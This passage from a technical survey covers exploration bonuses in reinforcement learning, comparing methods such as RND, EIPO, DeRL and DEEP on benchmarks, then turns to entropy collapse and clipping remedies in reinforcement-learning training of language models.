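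The pseudo-count agent and RND both became known through Montezuma's Revenge, but they used different learning algorithms and amounts of data, so their scores do not show how much each bonus contributed. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed these differences by adding each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for the other games, training for 200 million frames on each game.

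The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. ε fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames. The researchers also tested NoisyNets, which explores without a bonus by adding noise to the network's weights. The table gives final scores from the full version of the study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021). Bellemare and colleagues had classed the first seven games as hard to explore, with sparse rewards.

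| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts | RND | Curiosity, learned features | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −2 | −36 | −16 |
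| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 14,856 | 18,773 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and RND scored more than six times as much as ε-greedy, and RND, the newer method, did no better than pseudo-counts. In the other six hard games, no bonus brought a clear gain. Across all 60 games, RND finished above ε-greedy in 25, curiosity in 22 and pseudo-counts in 18, while NoisyNets did so in 44. Many of these differences are small, but a few are large. In Chopper Command, for example, RND scored 2,675 and ε-greedy scored 12,578.

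Whether a game needs a bonus also depends on the learning algorithm. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, PPO without a bonus scored 0 in Venture and 105 in Private Eye. Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration scored 1,592 and 26,039 in the same games with about a tenth of the frames. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow has less need of a bonus because it uses a replay buffer. The agent can learn from a stored transition many times, even a rare one, without a bonus to draw it back to the same place.

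Because tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have favoured bonuses that are too large for easier games, the study also retuned pseudo-counts and RND on five other games. The best weight for pseudo-counts fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, while RND's stayed the same, and neither bonus did better on easy games outside the tuning set. Training for a billion frames did not help on the hard games either, except for RND in Montezuma's Revenge. The study tested the RND bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used with it, so it does not measure what the complete method can achieve.

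### When the task reward leaves something to explore

Malegaonkar and colleagues examined which features of a task make a bonus useful. Besides the maze with an invisible path, they used two memory tasks. In the junction task, the agent sees only the nearest cells and must find and remember an object near the start to choose the correct branch at a distant junction. In the sequence task, the agent sees ten symbols on a fixed schedule and must repeat them in reverse order. The table compares two of their six network types, the GRU (an older recurrent network) and GatedDeltaNet (a newer design), with and without the E3B bonus.

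| Task | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | GatedDeltaNet, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, reward only for success | 14% | 18% | 17% | 63% |
| Maze, extra reward for revisiting tiles | 3% | 18% | 2% | 62% |
| Junction | 50% | 92% | 76% | 97% |
| Sequence | 90% | 90% | 33% | 31% |

In the maze, exploration helps only if the network can remember the path it found, so the bonus widened the gap between networks. A network without memory did worse with E3B. In the junction task, the agent must remember only one fact, and the bonus gives it a reason to look for the object. In the sequence task, the agent's actions do not affect which symbols it sees, so there is nothing to explore.

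The second row shows that an agent can still need a bonus when rewards are frequent. This version gives a reward of 0.1/128 whenever the agent re-enters a tile. At γ = 0.995, collecting this reward forever is worth at most 0.16, so reaching the goal, which gives a reward of 1, is still better. Yet without a bonus, no network succeeded in more than 7% of episodes. Adding E3B brought results back to the level it had reached when only success was rewarded. When the frequent rewards instead marked progress along the path, E3B was redundant or harmful.

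The size of a bonus is a poor predictor of whether it will work. In the version with a penalty for wrong steps, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty per step. NovelD, which rewards an increase in RND novelty on an agent's first visit to a state in an episode, gave a bonus of only 0.3 times the penalty. Both raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from zero to almost 60%. Chen (2021), in *Understanding Bonus-Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found that results also depend on the task in other ways. Irrelevant features such as colour can bias exploration, and agents that see only part of their environment can fall into "curiosity traps".

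### A bonus weight that adjusts itself

If the right bonus weight varies between tasks and over time, the learner could set it during training. Extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), from Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, does this by treating exploration as a constrained problem:

maximise J_task(π) + β J_bonus(π), subject to J_task(π) = max J_task(π′)

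J_task and J_bonus are the expected discounted sums of task reward and bonus, and the maximum runs over all policies π′. The agent may collect bonuses only if doing so does not lower its expected task return. In the loop example from the previous section, one lap lowers the task return from 1 to 0.9801, so the constraint rules out a single lap, however large the bonus.

The best possible task return is unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return instead. A multiplier μ, which cannot be negative, sets the penalty for falling short. The objective becomes

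J_task(π_mix) + β J_bonus(π_mix) + μ [J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task)]

where π_mix is the policy that receives the bonus and π_task is the one that does not. Collecting the terms shows that π_mix receives a reward of (1 + μ)r_task + βb at each step. The bonus weight relative to the task reward is therefore β/(1 + μ), which is β when μ = 0 and a fifth of β when μ = 4.

Training alternates between the two policies:

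1. The mixed policy acts and the task policy learns from its data, which lowers the objective. This continues until the objective stops falling.
2. The task policy acts and the mixed policy learns from its data, which raises the objective. This continues until the objective stops rising.
3. The learner changes μ to μ − η[J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task)], where η is a step size, and returns to step 1.

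Suppose μ = 1, η = 0.1 and the mixed policy earns 5 less task reward than the task policy. Then μ rises to 1.5, and the relative bonus weight falls from 0.5β to 0.4β. If the mixed policy instead earns more task reward than the task policy, μ falls and the relative bonus weight rises.

Each policy learns from data that the other collected. EIPO estimates returns from this data using PPO's clipped probability ratios, an approximation that assumes the two policies behave similarly. Switching between the policies after every update made results worse, probably because neither had trained for long enough.

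Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small grid with a reward at the top and a corridor of dots at the bottom. The dots appeared in new places every episode, so they kept producing RND bonuses. An agent trained on the sum of task reward and bonus did worse than one trained without a bonus, while EIPO did better than both. EIPO's multiplier fell until the agent began to find the task reward, then rose.

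They then tested the methods, all of which use PPO, on 61 Atari games with at least five random seeds per game. The table gives the probability that a run with one method scores higher than a run with another on the same game, averaged over games.

| Method | Beats PPO without a bonus | Loses to EIPO |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 49% | 60% |
| RND, task reward normalised | 54% | 57% |
| RND, normalised, with a declining weight | 57% | 59% |
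| Two policies without EIPO's constraint | 51% | 65% |
| EIPO | 65% | |

The method in the fourth row also trains a mixed policy and a task policy, and uses a KL penalty to keep them similar. Its poor result suggests that EIPO's advantage comes from the constraint rather than from having two policies. EIPO also remained effective on games that need exploration. On the games where RND beat PPO, EIPO's average score was 436 times PPO's and RND's was 385 times PPO's. The confidence intervals are very wide, so the difference is not evidence that EIPO was better than RND on these games. The two-policy method without the constraint averaged only 1.5 times PPO's score.

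A designer could instead search for the best fixed weight for each game. In six games, Chen and colleagues found no fixed weight that consistently improved RND, while EIPO did consistently well without being tuned for each game. In most games the multiplier rose over time, so the bonus had less influence. In Carnival the multiplier fell late in training, and the score jumped at the same time.

EIPO's practical constraint is weaker than the exact one. If the task policy is stuck in a poor solution and the mixed policy earns the same return, μ stops changing even though both policies are far from optimal. The method also needs a starting value for μ and a step size, and the best choices may depend on the bonus. With the same settings, replacing RND with curiosity based on learned features gave less consistent gains.

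### One policy explores and another exploits

Decoupled reinforcement learning (DeRL) removes the bonus from the final policy's objective. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) train an exploring policy on the task reward plus the bonus. The final policy, called the exploiting policy, learns from the data the exploring policy collects, using only the task reward, and never acts during training.

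A policy-gradient method normally assumes that its data come from the policy it is updating. DeRL corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each update by an importance weight:

ρ = π_exploit(a|s)/π_explore(a|s)

If the explorer takes an action 10% of the time and the exploiter would take it half the time, the action is underrepresented in the data, so its updates get a weight of five. If the explorer takes an action 90% of the time and the exploiter would take it half the time, the weight is 0.56. When the policies differ greatly, the weights can become extreme. An action with a probability of 0.1% under the explorer and 90% under the exploiter has a weight of 900, so one rare sample can dominate an update. The weights also correct only for the choice of action within a state, so the exploiter still learns little about states the explorer seldom visits. Q-learning does not need these weights,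 because its target uses the value of the best next action rather than the one the explorer took.

Schäfer and colleagues tested DeRL on two kinds of task. DeepSea is a grid of N × N cells in which the agent moves down one row at each step and must keep moving right to reach a goal in the far corner. With N = 20, an agent that acts at random gets there about once in a million episodes. In Hallway, the goal is partway along a corridor. The agent should stay there to collect more reward, but a novelty bonus encourages it to keep going. The table gives returns with a count bonus, averaged over all of training, so it reflects both how fast the agent learns and how well it performs at the end. A2C is a standard policy-gradient method.

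| Task | A2C, no bonus | A2C, bonus | Decoupled A2C | Decoupled PPO | Decoupled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, N = 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea, N = 14 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea, N = 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea, N = 24 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Hallway, goal after 10 cells | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
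| Hallway, goal after 20 cells | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
| Hallway, goal after 30 cells | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Decoupling did not reliably raise returns. Some decoupled agents reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents, but the version that worked varied by task. For example, decoupled Q-learning did well in DeepSea but failed in every Hallway task. Decoupling more clearly made agents less sensitive to the bonus weight. In the smallest DeepSea task, decoupled A2C and decoupled Q-learning came close to the best possible return for almost every weight from 0.01 to 100. In Hallway, however, all methods remained sensitive to the weight, and none learned much when it was very large or very small.

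### When the explorer's data are not enough

DeRL's uneven results fit a broader problem with learning from another agent's experience. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identical Q-learning networks on 57 Atari games. One agent played, and both learned from the same batches of its data. The passive agent, which did not play, generally performed far worse. On average, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states.

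The main cause was errors in the passive agent's estimates for actions that the active agent rarely took. If the active agent overrates a poor action, it tries the action and corrects the estimate from the result. The passive agent never tries the action itself, so its error can persist. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Even when it started as an exact copy of a skilled agent and learned from that agent's continuing play, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

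The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent acted more randomly, since the data then covered more actions. It also improved substantially when 10% to 20% of its data came from its own play, and with an equal mixture it matched the active agent. An exploring policy may therefore provide broad data, but that data cannot fully replace data from running the exploiting policy itself.

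Schäfer and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in DeepSea, where drops in the exploiter's return often coincided with unstable importance weights. Clipping the weights did not solve this. A KL penalty between the explorer's and exploiter's policies made returns steadier, even when the explorer received only the bonus. However, the stronger the penalty, the less the explorer can depart from what the exploiter already does.

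Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, let both policies influence every action. Their method, DEEP, trains a task policy on task reward alone and an exploring policy on the bonus alone, then acts according to

π_act(a|s) ∝ π_task(a|s) · π_explore(a|s)

In the three-action example from the first section, the task policy gives the best, middling and worst actions probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. If the exploring policy gives them 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, the agent takes them 32%, 49% and 19% of the time. The data then include many trials of the task policy's preferred action, and more trials of the other two than the task policy alone would produce.

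DEEP also recalculates the bonus whenever it uses a transition. Many agents instead store a bonus with each transition, so their replay buffers contain rewards for places that are no longer novel. DEEP updates the exploring policy more aggressively than would be safe for the task policy.

Whitney and colleagues compared DEEP with plain SAC and with SAC plus an ordinary bonus on four simulated control tasks, each in its original form and in a version that requires more exploration. In the original tasks, the ordinary bonus significantly hurt SAC in two and made no difference in the others. In the harder versions, it helped in two and hurt in two. DEEP did at least as well as plain SAC in all eight tasks and learned much faster in the harder versions. In a separate corridor task, SAC learned to reach only a nearby goal worth 0.1, while DEEP found that goal and then learned to reach one worth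 1.

Broad exploration can also take longer than random movement. When Whitney and colleagues put a very small goal close to the start, SAC found it sooner than DEEP. Under the product rule, an action that the task policy almost never takes stays rare however novel it is, so DEEP works best with a method like SAC that keeps the task policy random.

### Retraining after exploration

Another approach is to train the final policy after exploration is over. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Offline Retraining for Online RL* that, in practice, training ends before bonuses fade. A count bonus of 1/√N is still 0.01 after 10,000 visits, and at γ = 0.99 a bonus of that size at every step adds up to a discounted return of 1. Their method, OOO, lets an agent explore with a bonus, then trains a new policy on all the stored data using only the task reward.

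The retraining uses a pessimistic offline algorithm, which avoids relying on actions that the data do not cover. This addresses the passive agent's main weakness, but the algorithm also passes over good actions that the explorer never tried. When rewards are sparse, very few transitions may contain them, so the learner can also sample those transitions more often. For example, if one transition in a thousand earned a reward, the learner can draw half of each batch from the rewarded transitions without changing how the agent explores.

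On simulated manipulation tasks where training started with existing data, OOO improved the average performance of two base algorithms by 14% and 26%. On two sparse walking tasks without such data, it improved a third algorithm by 165%. OOO needs more computation but no more interaction with the environment, which is a good trade-off for a physical robot.

Morere and Ramos's agent, described earlier, separates only the values. It has one set for the task and another for exploration, and a single policy combines them. A designer can switch exploration off, or increase it if the agent seems stuck, without relearning either set. Separate values do not by themselves improve exploration, though. Whitney and colleagues tried a single policy that maximised the sum of separate task and exploration values, and it never outperformed the ordinary bonus.

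| Method | What it needs | What keeps the bonus out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIPO | Two similar policies that take turns acting | A penalty when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy | Both policies can be stuck at the same return |
| DeRL | A second policy and, for policy gradients, importance weights | The exploiting policy learns from task reward alone | The explorer's data may say little about the exploiter's choices |
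| DEEP | A task policy that stays random and a method that can reuse old data | The task policy learns from task reward alone | Novel actions stay rare if the task policy almost rules them out |
| OOO | Stored data and a further round of training | A new policy learns from task reward alone | Pessimism cannot recover good behaviour that the data do not cover |
| Separate values | Two value functions | The designer sets the exploration weight to zero | The designer must decide when to stop exploring |

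None of these methods guarantees that training finds the best policy for the task. DeRL, DEEP and OOO remove the bonus from the final policy's objective, but that policy still depends on what the bonus led the agent to discover. If the explorer spends all of training in front of a noisy television, the exploiting policy can learn only from data about the television.

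## Entropy collapse in language-model training

Language models trained with RLVR often lose most of their policy entropy early in training. The model then gives nearly the same answer each time it attempts a problem, so a GRPO group contains few alternatives to learn from. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, reports this entropy collapse with plain PPO and plain GRPO.

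At each position in an answer, the model has a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary, and training logs usually report the average entropy of these distributions. Most of these entropies are low from the start, because grammar or arithmetic often leaves only one sensible next token. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. Before training, a single token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions. After 360 steps, that rose to 86% of positions.

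### Why the updates lower entropy

Let p(v) be the probability of token v at one position and z(v) its logit. If an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(v), the softmax formula gives

Δp(v) = p(v) · [Δz(v) − Σ p(u)Δz(u)]

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The entropy H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) changes, to first order, by

ΔH = −Σ Δp(v) · [log p(v) + 1]

The 1 has no effect, because the changes in probability add up to zero. Substituting the first equation into the second leaves

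ΔH = −Cov(log p, Δz)

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy therefore falls when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones.

In the three-action problem with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the logit gradients are 0.007, 0.036 and −0.043. Their covariance with the log-probabilities is 0.014, so a step size of 0.4 lowers entropy by about 0.006 nats. About 68% of this fall comes from the worst action and another 22% from the best action. Both are rare and become rarer, although the best action should gain probability. Because both changes lower entropy, they cannot be told apart from the entropy curve alone.

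Under the policy gradient, Δz(v) is proportional to p(v)A(v), where A(v) is the advantage of token v. A pretrained model's likely tokens are often its better ones, which makes the covariance positive. When an unlikely token is better, the covariance can be negative and entropy can rise.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) checked the covariance formula on 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 pairs (95.5%), with a median error of 12.7% of the observed change. This confirms that the first-order formula stays accurate over many updates, but does not explain why the updates had a positive covariance.

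Entropy collapses partly because most sampled tokens are already likely. Raising the probability of a likely token concentrates the distribution, while lowering it spreads probability to the alternatives. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of collapse. To counter it, they reduce the weight of these tokens in the loss.

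Jin and colleagues found that less varied training problems generally led to lower entropy. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) saw much lower entropy with 32 training examples than with 1,000. They added 384 general-knowledge questions and rewarded answers whose entropy rose and fell as it did on those questions. In physics and programming, this method with 32 examples beat ordinary training with 1,000 for all three models tested. In medicine, it matched ordinary training for the smallest model and fell well short for the other two.

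An influential early account treated lost entropy as the price of a higher score. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. They fitted the relation

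R = −a·e^H + b

where R is the test score and a and b are fitted constants. A fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.25 nats raises the predicted score by 0.36a, and a further fall to zero raises it by 0.28a. At zero entropy, the score reaches its ceiling of b − a. The fit describes runs in which nothing kept entropy up, so it does not establish that a higher score requires lower entropy.

### Why a plain entropy bonus is fragile

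The obvious remedy is to add the entropy term from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning to the loss. With language models, this often has little effect or makes results worse. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, attribute the problem to the combination of a huge vocabulary and long answers. If a share ε of the probability goes to ruinous tokens at each step, an answer of T tokens avoids them all with probability

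(1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.1%, 90% of 100-token answers avoid bad tokens, but only 14% of 2,000-token answers do. To keep 90% of the longer answers free of them, ε would have to be about 0.005%. This calculation assumes the model never recovers from a bad token, which is too pessimistic for a model that checks its work.

A large vocabulary also makes the entropy coefficient hard to set. Suppose one token has a reward of 1 and 150,000 others have a reward of 0. Under the softmax solution derived earlier, the zero-reward tokens have a combined probability of 0.03% at α = 0.05 but 87% at α = 0.1. With only ten zero-reward tokens, their combined probability at α = 0.1 would be 0.05%.

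Language-model training normally uses much smaller coefficients, such as 0.001, but it also suppresses bad tokens less strongly than this exact solution does. The learner estimates the reward gradient from a few answers, in which most rare tokens never appear, but the entropy gradient covers the whole vocabulary at every position. If all the answers in a GRPO group earn the same reward, the reward gradient is zero and the entropy term acts alone. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) observed that with a plain entropy bonus, entropy grew rapidly and training became unstable.

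Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, give a bound on how much of the entropy term concerns rare tokens. The gradient of entropy multiplies each token's change in probability by 1 + log p(v), apart from the sign. At most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more, so in a vocabulary of V tokens the sizes of these factors for the rest add up to at least

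(V − 1/δ) · |1 + log δ|

For a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and δ = 0.0001, the bound is about 1.17 million. Hu and colleagues say this pressure accumulates as the answer gets longer. However, the softmax gradient also multiplies each token's factor by the token's tiny probability, so the bound overstates the effect on the model. For this reason, Hu and colleagues describe the total as a diagnostic.

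Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on answer length. On competition mathematics, mild entropy bonuses improved accuracy with a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it from 4,096 tokens upwards. The size of the loss depended heavily on the coefficient. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy from 64.1% to zero at 512 tokens, while a coefficient of 0.001 lowered it by only 0.9 points.

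Hu and colleagues tested the role of rare tokens by varying which tokens the bonus covered. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.9% without a bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the full vocabulary and 58.1% with a bonus over only the likely tokens. The comparison supports their explanation, but one problem is worth 3.3 points and they did not repeat the training runs.

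### Raising the upper clipping bound

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of answers, and a clipping rule limits how far each token's probability can move. Let r be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch. The learner maximises the smaller of

r·A and clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A

where clip forces r into the stated range. For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient stops once r exceeds 1 + ε_high. For one with a negative advantage, it stops once r falls below 1 − ε_low.

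Both ε values are normally 0.2. The update then stops directly raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, whereas a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. The upper bound therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones. *DAPO* raises only the upper bound, a change called clip-higher. With ε_high = 0.28, the rare token can reach 0.0128 in one batch. If it reached the bound in every batch, it would rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. *DAPO* leaves the lower bound unchanged because loosening it would let the update reduce token probabilities towards zero.

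Park and colleagues separate the change in entropy into parts caused by the rewards and by each clipping bound. Clipping at the upper bound lowers entropy because it stops rare tokens from gaining probability, while clipping at the lower bound raises entropy because it stops them from losing it. In a controlled test, they copied a model after its first update on a batch, then made the second update on each copy with a different clipping rule. The upper bound lowered entropy by 0.0016 nats, about three times as much as the lower bound raised it.

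Entropy can fall even when the rewards contain no information. Park and colleagues observed this when they trained models on random rewards with both clipping bounds at 0.2. Entropy stayed roughly constant when they started from a randomly initialised model, whose probabilities were almost uniform, so the effect depends on the concentrated distributions that pretraining produces.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with correct rewards, using three random seeds. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks. Mean accuracy is the average over 32 answers per problem.

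| Clipping | pass@32 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7% | 38.0 ± 1.0% |
| No lower bound | 50.2 ± 4.7% | 35.6 ± 1.8% |
| No upper bound | 58.5 ± 2.6% | 38.2 ± 3.1% |

Removing the upper bound helped the model solve more problems in 32 attempts but hardly changed its accuracy on a single attempt.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, setting ε_high to 0.28 prevented collapse and raised entropy. Setting ε_low to 0.28 produced the most severe collapse, while lowering it to 0.12 made collapse less severe. More updates per batch strengthened the effect of clipping, so entropy fell faster with the default bounds and rose faster with the raised upper bound.

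### Restricting the tokens with the highest covariance

Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that act on the tokens contributing most to the covariance. Both give each sampled token the score

c = (log π − average log π) · (A − average A)

with averages taken over the batch. Clip-Cov randomly chooses a small share of the tokens whose scores lie in a set range and removes them from the gradient. In Cao and colleagues' settings, the share is 0.02% and the range is 1 to 5. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens but adds a penalty to their loss:

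loss = PPO loss + β · KL(π_old‖π)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, so the penalty slows the current update but does not tie the model to a fixed reference.

Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is 0. A token with a probability of 99% in a correct answer with advantage 1 has a score of 0.29. A token with a probability of 1% in a wrong answer with advantage −1 has a score of 4.3. In this example, only the rare token falls within Clip-Cov's range of 1 to 5, so the method protects unlikely tokens from further drops in probability.

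Yu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In their trained models, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance in unsuccessful answers, compared with 5% to 18% in successful ones. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' finding about positive advantages, because Yu and colleagues measured how concentrated the covariance is within each kind of answer rather than which kind contributes more in total.

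Practitioners report mixed results with Clip-Cov. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed or exploded under several earlier settings, including clip-higher alone, but stayed within a stable range with Clip-Cov. Training with Clip-Cov failed completely in one of Yu and colleagues' runs, described below.

### Entropy targets and selected tokens

As in soft actor-critic, the learner can adjust the entropy coefficient during training to meet a target. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the learner keeps a number c and compares the current entropy H with a target δ:

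- If H is below δ, the learner applies the entropy bonus with coefficient c and then raises c by a small step.
- If H is at or above δ, the learner switches the bonus off and lowers c by the same step.

They set the entropy target δ to the model's entropy before training. Entropy fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus, so the improvement did not depend on a permanent loss of entropy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on long training runs, found that both clip-higher and an adaptive bonus reduced collapse, but warned that the entropy target is sensitive and needs careful calibration.

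Huang and colleagues' method, trust region entropy (TRE), restricts the bonus to plausible tokens. At each position, it takes either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 99%. It rescales their probabilities to sum to one, computes the entropy of the result and multiplies it by log V/log K, where V is the vocabulary size and K is the size of the set. The bonus then shifts probability among plausible tokens without raising the logits of the rest.

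On Countdown, the 99% version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.4% to 75.3%, while a plain bonus raised it to 72.6%. Both bonuses used a coefficient of 0.001, but their strengths differed. With two tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, the multiplier is about 17, so part of the accuracy difference could come from bonus strength rather than the choice of tokens.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, also select positions in the answer. They look for places where the model faces a real choice, using the score

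s = H′/log K + 0.3 · 2p₂/(p₁ + p₂)

where H′ is the entropy over the K plausible tokens and p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. The second fraction is 1 when the top two tokens are tied and 0.2 when they have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Positions scoring above the answer's 80th percentile get most of the weight in the entropy bonus. They often contain words such as "Therefore" or "Let", which begin a new step of reasoning. A further penalty applies when the weighted entropy drops below a set fraction of its initial value.

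In experiments, the method raised majority-vote accuracy from 35.5% under GRPO to 41.6%. Average accuracy per answer rose less, from 30.3% to 32.7%. Removing the position weights lowered majority-vote accuracy to 38.3%, and removing the penalty instead lowered it to 38.8%.

Hu and colleagues encourage variety between whole answers rather than between individual tokens. They generate half of each group of answers from the ordinary prompt and half from the prompt with a random number from 1 to 10 added. The objective rewards entropy on the ordinary prompts and penalises it twice as strongly on the numbered ones. The model can then be confident in each answer while different numbers lead to different approaches. Average accuracy was 0.2 to 4.0 points higher than with GRPO on four models. They did not test using the same number every time, so it is unclear how much varying the number contributed.

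### Gains over a common baseline

Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different data and models, so the table shows each method's gain or loss, in percentage points, against the unmodified algorithm in the same experiments. That algorithm is PPO in the first column, which covers one mathematics benchmark, and GRPO in the others, which average results over five.

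| Method | Huang and colleagues, 1.5B | Yang and colleagues, 1.5B | Hu and colleagues, 7B | Yu and colleagues, 3B | Yu and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy bonus | −0.4 | +0.8 | | | |
| *DAPO*, including clip-higher | | | −2.5 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| Clip-Cov | | +1.3 | −1.9 | +3.3 | −3.1 |
| KL-Cov | +1.2 | +1.3 | −1.9 | −1.1 | +4.0 |
| Adaptive coefficient | | +2.1 | −0.8 | | |
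| Plausible tokens only | +1.2 | | | | |
| Selected positions | | +2.4 | | | |

No method tested in more than two of these columns improved on the baseline every time. KL-Cov gained 4.0 points in one set of experiments and lost 1.9 in another, although both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last two rows come from the inventors' own tests. The inventors of the covariance methods also got better results than most later tests did. Their reported average gains over GRPO, listed on the *Recipe* page of the documentation for the training library verl, are 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one.

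### Whether entropy predicts performance

Jin and colleagues found that whether models with more entropy performed better depended on the task and the number of attempts, which suggests that entropy alone does not measure useful exploration. For models trained only on mathematics, entropy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with average accuracy on a programming benchmark and +0.63 with accuracy at following instructions. On the 2023 AMC, a mathematics competition, the correlation was −0.13 for average accuracy and +0.59 for pass@64. Park and colleagues likewise found, across 15 clipping settings, that entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

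In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training also made models more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. This overconfidence was greater in runs with more severe entropy collapse, and it makes a model's probabilities less useful for spotting its mistakes.

Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on the same 8,000 problems. The objectives were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO, which uses entropy to adjust the advantages, and GTPO, which limits the growth of entropy. The objectives' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy, and the most accurate objectives varied with model size and benchmark. GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet its models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 63.8% and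 71.8% for GRPO.

Their explanation is that one entropy figure mixes several kinds of uncertainty. For complete answers Y and a verifier's verdict R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the total splits exactly into

H(Y) = H(R) + p₊·H(Y | R = 1) + p₋·H(Y | R = 0)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of success and failure. The first term is uncertainty about whether the model will succeed. The others measure the variety of its successful and failed answers.

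Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, choosing evenly among 4 correct answers when it succeeds and among 16 wrong ones when it fails. Its entropy is 2.77 nats. If training raises its success rate to 90% and all the correct answers remain equally likely, as do the wrong ones, entropy falls to 1.85 nats. Entropy also falls to about 1.85 nats if training raises the success rate to only 58% and the model gives just one of the correct answers, with the wrong ones still equally likely. The first model is more accurate and still gives all four correct answers, even though both have about the same entropy.

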